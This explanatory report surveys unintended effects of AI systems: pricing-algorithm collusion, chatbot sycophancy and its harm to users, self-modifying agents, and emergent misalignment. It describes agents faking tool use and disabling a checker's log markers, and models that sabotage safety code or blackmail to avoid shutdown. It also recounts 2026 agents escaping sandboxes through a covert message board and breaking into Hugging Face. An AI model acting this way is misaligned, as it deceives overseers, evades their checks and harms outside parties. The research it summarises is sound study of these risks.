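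new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

α sets how fast the program learns. Because the formula includes the next situation, the profit lost in a price war gradually lowers the estimate for undercutting. In simulated markets, the programs consistently learned to charge high prices. When one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a limited time, then gradually returned to the high price. The result held when the researchers changed the number of firms, gave them different costs or made demand uncertain.

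Simulated markets are far simpler than real ones, so the next step was to look for the effect in real prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody outside the companies knew which stations had bought it, so the study looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly in several ways within a few weeks. About 30% of stations showed such changes, mostly in mid-2017.

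Even a correct list of adopters would not show what caused higher margins (the gap between a station's price and the wholesale price), because a station might buy the software in response to changes already under way in local business. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A decision at headquarters makes a station more likely to get the software but should have little to do with local conditions. The estimate would still be wrong if headquarters decided for reasons that also affected local margins.

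In a 2021 version of their paper, Assad and colleagues reported that margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. This suggests the software did more than help stations judge what drivers would pay, since that should have raised margins at stations without competitors too. In the 2020 version, they looked at places with exactly two stations. Margins there didn't change when one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. For a station earning 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise in margin would add about 2 cents to the price, which is a much smaller percentage increase.

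Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude that the software may have softened competition. The pattern fits the simulations, but it doesn't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or reached high prices in some other way.

Companies can now also use language models to set prices, and these models don't have to learn a market from scratch. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). This doesn't mean that the airline's prices are collusive. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues, who tested whether agents built on language models reach high prices without being told to collude. They present their experiments as the first on the question.

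Such studies usually pair identical or nearly identical agents, but real competitors are rarely so alike. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* examines agents that differ in patience and in how much they know about rivals' past prices. Differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain. In the petrol example, a station with a δ of 0.9 would be willing to keep its price high, but a rival with a δ of 0.5 would undercut it. This protection would weaken if many competitors used a few similar models with similar instructions.

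### Noticing the effects and undoing them

Facebook's own staff noticed problems within months, but the company didn't say until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. The public learned of the staff's findings the next month, more than three and a half years after the announcement. Most of the delay inside the company therefore came after staff had noticed the problems. Nobody there seems to have wanted angrier politics, but after the first internal reports, managers knew about this side effect and weighed it against engagement.

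High petrol margins across a market are harder for station owners to notice. Each owner sees profits rise, as intended, and may not know whether the station across the road uses the software too. Economists found the effect only when they compared many local markets, about three years after the software spread. Regulators also have fewer legal grounds to act, because competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, and these programs may raise margins without one.

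A company can change a feed's weights or switch off a pricing program in a day, but the effects on people may last longer. In an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, users who left X's algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found through it, and after seven weeks their political views were no different from those of users who had stayed.

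## What happened when chatbots were trained on their users' approval?

A company can train a chatbot on its users' approval much as a social media service retrains its feed on clicks. ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI can use these ratings as part of the score in reinforcement learning. The ratings are a proxy objective, because people sometimes like answers that are wrong or bad for them. Training on them can encourage sycophancy, or flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

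### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). In the first, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The second explained that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are separate scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving the model's memory of its users and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

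A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5. User ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. The total depends on how much weight the ratings get:

| Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
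| 20% | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Training favours the candid answer until the weight on user approval passes 40%. It then favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher by the same margin. OpenAI did not say what weights it used.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use prepared questions, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their responses with other people's. The users who tried it seemed to like it. But the test measured ratings, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well on it, much as it would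 on the new reward signal.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

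OpenAI said that during those days the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes it endorsing harmful statements. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people acted on such answers.

The case shows that a routine update can change how a chatbot treats a huge number of people in a way its developer did not want. The evidence that the ratings caused the change is weaker, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. People also made every important decision, including withdrawing the update. OpenAI acted far faster than Facebook did in dealing with the side effects of its 2018 ranking change, probably because users could see the flattery in individual answers.

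OpenAI has since said it will test models for sycophancy before release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results look good.

### An earlier experiment with simulated users

Subtler sycophancy might have lasted longer. About six months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model could learn to manipulate only the users who would reward it for doing so.

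The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other AI models played the users and rated Llama's answers. The researchers trained Llama on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned errors, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, a chatbot therapist learned to encourage users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs.

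Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy scenario again with only 2% of users rating such encouragement highly. The model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

Ordinary tests are bad at detecting this. If a model misbehaves only with 2% of users, its average score can change by at most 2 percentage points. A test that includes no such users will show no change. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users looked no worse than the original.

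The researchers tried two remedies, and both partly backfired. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it did improve benchmark scores. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

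The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often that happens in real products. All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the susceptible ones to be gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the effect remained when they did not tell the model about those traits. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, also learned harmful behaviour. But the training rewarded only high simulated ratings, whereas OpenAI used ratings alongside other signals.

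### How sycophancy affects people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common chatbot flattery is and how it affects people.

The researchers first gave 11 AI models three sets of prompts and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or was planning to do. One set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which other members had judged the writer to be at fault.

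| Prompts | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 disputes in which Reddit users blamed the writer | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions | no figure | 47% |

In their summary, Cheng and colleagues say the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. They seem to mean percentage points, since 49 is roughly the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero.

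The rates also leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. If it endorsed 47% of those, it explicitly approved of about one in ten of all the statements. That is still a high rate, given that the statements include actions such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the user's actions and another to disapprove of them.

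Participants who got the sycophantic version were more convinced that they were right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5 and 1.0 points in the imagined disputes and 0.5 in the live conversations. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

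Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher and, in the live conversations, were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. A colder, more machine-like style did not change that effect either.

The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show how endorsed and criticised participants differed, but not how far a flattering chatbot moves people from what they would have thought on their own. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The experiments also measured people's intentions after one conversation,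 not what happened to their relationships.

### Distress among ChatGPT users

Most worries about sycophancy concern people in a more fragile state than the participants in these experiments. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15%, including some of the same people, seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally.

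These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. As The Decoder, a technology news site, calculated:

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people with signs of suicidal planning or intent

Small measurement errors could change the results greatly. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 people would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that its method produces some false alarms, because a stricter one would miss more people who need help. It expects the estimates to change as its methods improve. The clinicians who assessed the chatbot's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

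**These rates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.** Some people in any population have these conditions, as OpenAI points out, and someone in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because of it. To find out whether ChatGPT adds to the number, researchers would need to compare its users with, for example, similar people who don't use it or who use a less sycophantic version.

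The figures do show how many vulnerable people a change in the model could reach. A chatbot can confirm a delusion it did not cause. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5, a later model, had reduced unsuitable replies in difficult mental health conversations by about 65%. Training can evidently reduce such replies as well as increase them.

### What Anthropic found in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude in December 2025. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead to actions that conflict with the user's values.

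A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic puts the rate at about 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and about 1 in 6,000 for actions. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

In severe cases of distorted beliefs, Claude might repeatedly confirm that government agents were following the user, or that the user was a prophet. The most common cause was sycophantic agreement, and Claude seldom invented the false belief. Users brought a suspicion, asked Claude to confirm it, and built on Claude's confirmation, so the distortion often grew as the conversation went on. This feedback loop happened within a single conversation and involved no retraining.

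Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their values, for example by sending a message written by Claude and then regretting it. The true rates may be higher, since many people would never return to tell the chatbot what happened.

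The figures for severe risk are less precise than their decimal places make them look. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. Moderate risks to users' beliefs were about five times as common as severe ones. If the classifier wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those errors could account for about half of the severe total.

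The study also helps explain why user ratings are a poor safeguard. Conversations with moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but not when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Users who still believe what the chatbot told them have no reason to complain, so the ratings a company trains on include approval of some of its chatbot's worst answers.

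Paid raters and automatic scores do not completely solve this. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear. People may have begun to discuss more personal matters with Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings.

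### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy has decreased in some models, but it has not disappeared. In January 2026, Anthropic said that its rate had been falling from one generation of Claude to the next. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in December 2025 the company had described its latest models as "the least sycophantic of any to date". These are Anthropic's assessments of its own products. Cheng and colleagues independently tested models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, but the rates they found may not apply to newer models.

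In October, Sandle (2026) reported in *Why do large language models agree with users* that many of the most advanced models still agreed with users who were wrong. The same month, Coirault (2026) reported in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* that a research team had reduced this tendency.

Better training may not be enough, because users often ask for answers that harm them. In the conversations Anthropic studied, people asked Claude who was right or what to do, and usually accepted the reply with little resistance. Anthropic therefore expects that reducing sycophancy will help but will not by itself stop people from handing their decisions to a chatbot.

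## What happens in experiments where AI systems change themselves?

Several research groups have let AI systems change their own code, memory or weights and tested them before and after. The systems usually got better at the tasks their developers scored. In most of the safety tests, they also became more likely to do harmful things, though nobody intended this. Many of the experiments are small or artificial, so they are better evidence that systems can become more harmful this way than of how often they would in ordinary use.

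### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that improves by rewriting its own program. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a very simple agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and only the harness changed. Each round had five steps:

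1. The program picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent read the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposed a new feature.
3. It wrote that feature into a copy of its code, which became a new agent.
4. The new agent tried 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it worked at all, and another 140 if it was among the best so far.
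5. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it had scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the new features were ones a human engineer might have added, such as the ability to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, or to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

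Two comparison runs did worse. In one, the program kept no archive and always built on the latest agent, so a bad change held back everything after it. In the other, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. The second result matters more for recursive self-improvement because it suggests the improved agents were also better at improving agents.

The 50% figure is probably a little too high. It is the score of the best of about 80 agents, and the researchers chose that agent using the same tasks, so some of its lead was luck. Most of the gain was real, though. On the Polyglot tasks, which were not used to develop the agents, the final agent solved 28.9% and the starting agent solved 14.2%. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the starting agent solved 19%.

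People still chose the model, the benchmark and the rules for picking parent agents, and one run took about two weeks. Later systems loosen some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes one successor that evaluates agents by all their descendants and another that rewrites its tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

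### How the agent gamed a check

A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear case of reward hacking. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up its tool use, writing out a command and a report that all the tests had passed when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues had the Darwin Gödel Machine try to fix this.

Progress was measured using special markers that the harness added to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. When a model made up tool use that hadn't happened, it tended to imitate the log's format, including the markers. A checking program therefore searched the model's own text for markers and lowered the score if it found any.

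One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with legitimate changes. It came from a line of agents that had tried fixes such as deleting invented results. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, but it had disobeyed its instructions and stopped logging the markers that the checker looked for. The model could still invent tool use without the checker detecting it. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when they left it visible.

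This run shows that hiding a check is not enough if the agent can edit the records the check relies on. It was a single run with three coding tasks, so we can't estimate from it how often a self-editing agent would disable a check. The researchers could trace the perfect score to one edit because the archive kept every code change.

### Misevolution

Misevolution is harmful drift that occurs, without any attack, in an agent that changes its own memory, tools or training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Your Agent May Misevolve* and tested four routes by which an agent can change. It can retrain its own weights (the model route), save lessons from past tasks (the memory route), create or download tools, or adjust its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows.

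| Route | What the system did | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained itself on coding problems it had invented | Refused requests to write malware | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Model | Trained itself to operate a computer | Completed unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | Saved strategies from ordinary programming tasks | Refused requests to write malware | 99.4% | 54.4% |
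| Tools | Made a tool and used it again on a riskier task | Unsafe outcome | no comparison | 65.5% |
| Workflow | Rearranged its steps to score higher on coding | Refused requests to write malware | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The memory result is striking because the agent had learned only from 50 ordinary software problems and its weights had not changed. But the agent did not always produce working malware when it stopped refusing. Refusals fell by 45 percentage points, while the share of requests that succeeded rose by 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%.

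The workflow result came from how the new workflow selected answers. It generated three and chose the best, which helped with coding. For a malware request, however, the most detailed answer tended to be chosen, and it was often the most harmful.

In the tool tests, an agent would make a tool suited to one job and use it unchanged in another. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Shao and colleagues also planted malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The model that refused most often did so only 7.3% of the time.

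Drift can be gradual or sudden. When models trained themselves on invented coding problems, their safety scores fell slowly over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its memory linked refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers had jumped. This feedback loop resembles the one in which a chatbot learns flattery from its users' ratings, but it needed no retraining.

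Some of the figures look worse than they are. The self-trained coding model refused fewer than a third of malware requests even before it trained itself, so it had little safety training to lose. On a broader set of 400 harmful requests, four self-trained models gave safe answers 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points less often than before, a much smaller decline.

The damage on the model route may come mainly from further training in general, rather than from self-direction. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that people can weaken a model's safeguards by training it further (fine-tuning it) on harmless data. Shao and colleagues did not separate the two causes by comparing their self-trained models with models that people had trained on similar tasks. Self-training would still matter, because it could repeat the damage many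 times without anyone checking.

### Why harmless experience makes agents less safe

The memory effect might simply come from longer inputs, since saved notes add to a model's input and long inputs can make models less reliable. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They had agents built on seven models complete harmless tasks and save notes, then gave them harmful requests. All seven carried out more of the harmful requests than they had without notes.

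In one version of the test, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. Replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length brought the rates back to 38% and 17%, so the increase came from the content of the notes rather than their length.

The notes described how to finish tasks but contained little about when to refuse one. The agents became less safe when they retrieved more notes at a time, although each note was harmless by itself. In a minority of cases, the notes only fixed formatting mistakes that had stopped the agent from completing a harmful task, so the agent had become more able to do harm but not necessarily more willing.

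Adding refusal examples to the memory reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) reports better results from checking skills both when an agent saves them and when it reuses them. These checks blocked the spread of unsafe skills, and one version kept the agent almost as useful as an unprotected agent.

### Newer models and weak warnings

Newer models have the same problem, with one exception. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (February 2026) gave 11 models memories of earlier interactions and tested them on ten cases each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In customer service, ten of the models gave unsafe responses in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 10% without the memories. The other model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any field.

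The researchers wrote the memories themselves, and the memories suggested that a shortcut such as an unauthorised refund would earn a good rating. The test therefore measures how models respond to misleading experience. A real agent might rarely collect so much misleading experience, or might also receive complaints from the people its shortcuts had harmed.

Warnings in the agents' instructions did little against misleading memories, and the rate for the ten models in customer service stayed between 70% and 100%. Warnings about downloaded code helped some models much more. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of accepting software with planted malicious code fell from 95% to 3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 86% to 3%. The rate for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, only fell from 88% to 87%.

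In another test by Liu and colleagues, self-modification made agents slightly safer. Agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They could rewrite the file that held their basic instructions. The researchers then gave one of the rewritten files to four models and exposed each model to 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The rewritten file reduced the number of successful attacks on every model, from 16 to 10 for the most vulnerable one.

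This result is based on a single rewritten file. It may also be due to what the agents had been reading, since about a quarter of randomly sampled Moltbook posts discussed safety or attacks. If so, the direction of drift depends largely on what an agent learns from, and a developer could make an agent more careful by choosing that material.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (November 2026) found reports of declining safety on all four routes, nearly all from tests with text or code. It treats whether a self-changing system can stay safe when no person has any influence over its goals, feedback or actions as an unsolved question.

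### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Training on one task can change how a model behaves on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. The training data was deliberately bad, so the experiment didn't show whether normal training could have the same effect.

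*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that was closer to normal training. It used coding tasks from the company's own reinforcement learning. The researchers chose tasks they knew a model could cheat on and gave the model information about how to cheat. One trick was to end the program before any test ran, in a way that looked like success.

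After the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in other ways. It went along with malicious requests and pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about different ones. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary chat-based safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

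Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The third is called inoculation prompting. The idea is that if cheating breaks no rule, learning to cheat does not also teach the model to break rules elsewhere. The model still cheats on the coding tasks, but it misbehaves much less in other situations.

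Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both the spread of misbehavior and the remedy outside Anthropic. They trained Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail. The instructions hinted at two ways to cheat. Models that learned to cheat were more likely to misbehave in invented situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models given inoculation prompts also learned to cheat, but they did about as well in these situations as models that had never learned to cheat.

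Jose and Stastny then tested whether developers could protect a model before training they did not control. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after the coding training, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in different runs on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

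The documents changed what the model said about cheating but did not stop cheating from spreading to other behaviour. This weakens the hope that developers can set a system's values once and then let it train itself. It also suggests that asking a model about its values may be a poor way to predict how later training will change it.

The remedies are also less certain to work than the first results suggested. In another replication, cited by Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

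In both the Anthropic study and the Llama replication, the researchers made it easy for the models to discover how to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which offers a small public test for studying reward hacking, points out that experiments on large private systems leave it unclear whether reinforcement learning creates reward hacking or brings out something the model had already picked up from earlier training.

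### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can sometimes pass a trait to another model through data that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a "student" model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls over 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

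The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model, probably because they share the same starting weights. Adjusting the student's weights to imitate the teacher's number-writing can then make other parts of its behaviour more like the teacher's too. If this happened in real development, a company could not remove a fault from AI-written training data just by deleting every passage that showed it.

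Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. With an add-on of the right size, one student named wolves 50% of the time, compared with 9% before training. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction used in training, the rate fell to 13%. When they trained all the weights instead of an add-on, the effect disappeared.

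These tests mainly used two open models with 4 billion and 7 billion weights. Nief and colleagues could not examine the OpenAI models that had shown subliminal learning most reliably, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. On current evidence, subliminal learning looks like an unreliable way for faults to pass from one generation of models to the next, but researchers have not ruled it out for the largest models.

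### Models trained on their own output

An older worry is that models will get steadily worse if they train on text that other models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next one, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

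When each generation of a model learns from text written by the one before, rare information disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain bird, and each generation learns from 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of the first 1,000 sentences mentions the bird, in which case no later generation can learn about it. After ten generations, the chance that mentions of the bird have vanished is about 84%.

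The experiment replaced most or all of the real text at each step, which developers have no reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept all the real data and added each generation's output to it. For a simple statistical model whose first generation has error E, they proved that the error after n generations is:

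if new data replaces the old: n × E

if new data joins the old: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten generations, the error is 10E in the first case and about 1.5E in the second. The error in the second case never exceeds about 1.64E, however long the process continues, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. Experiments with small language and image models showed the same pattern.

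Developers who have a stock of real data can therefore largely avoid model collapse. This remedy is harder to apply to an agent that learns from its own work, because there may be no separate record of how that work should have been done.

### Can good behaviour spread too?

Good behaviour can also carry over from one situation to another. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this in older Claude models.

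One method was to train a model to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. The person, not the AI, faced the choice in these examples, but the model's own misbehaviour in the fictional scenarios still fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced misbehaviour by more than two thirds. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice training worked because it taught the model ethical reasoning as well as the right answers.

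Training directly on scenarios like those in the test was less useful, because the model did better on the test but not on separate audits. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* notes that after such training, a good test score is no longer strong evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. A self-improving system that used such a test as its score could have the same problem.

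OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found much less transfer in early experiments that trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before its reasoning training. The bad documents made the model worse on closely related tests, but this effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training, which suggests that harmful influences can fade as well as helpful ones. On more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference.

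Training for good behaviour can therefore carry over well or hardly at all, depending on the method and on what the model learns afterwards. Developers still have to test a model to find out which, and a system that often retrained itself would need new tests each time.

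## What have autonomous agents done that nobody asked for?

During 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems several times without being asked to. The best-documented cases all happened during cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to find a way into a practice target. The largest case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

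### The Hugging Face incident

The trouble began in May, two months before the break-in, when OpenAI was training several research models with reinforcement learning. It did not plan to release these models. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer cut off from other systems, and many of the training tasks did not permit it to use the internet or contact other agents. But it could install software from a shared internal store. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 12 May an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the store into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to get onto the internet.

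| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another notes during training, then reached the internet | Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw message-board activity and forbidden internet use |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store during a cybersecurity test | An alert led staff to the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test need not stop |
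| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which also erased the board, and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Started a new board and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests |

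Some of OpenAI's staff therefore knew about the message board weeks before the break-in. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or what the messages meant. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, but the agents found others within two days of the restart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that in a separate test, another internal model found and used a means of access that earlier agents had left behind.

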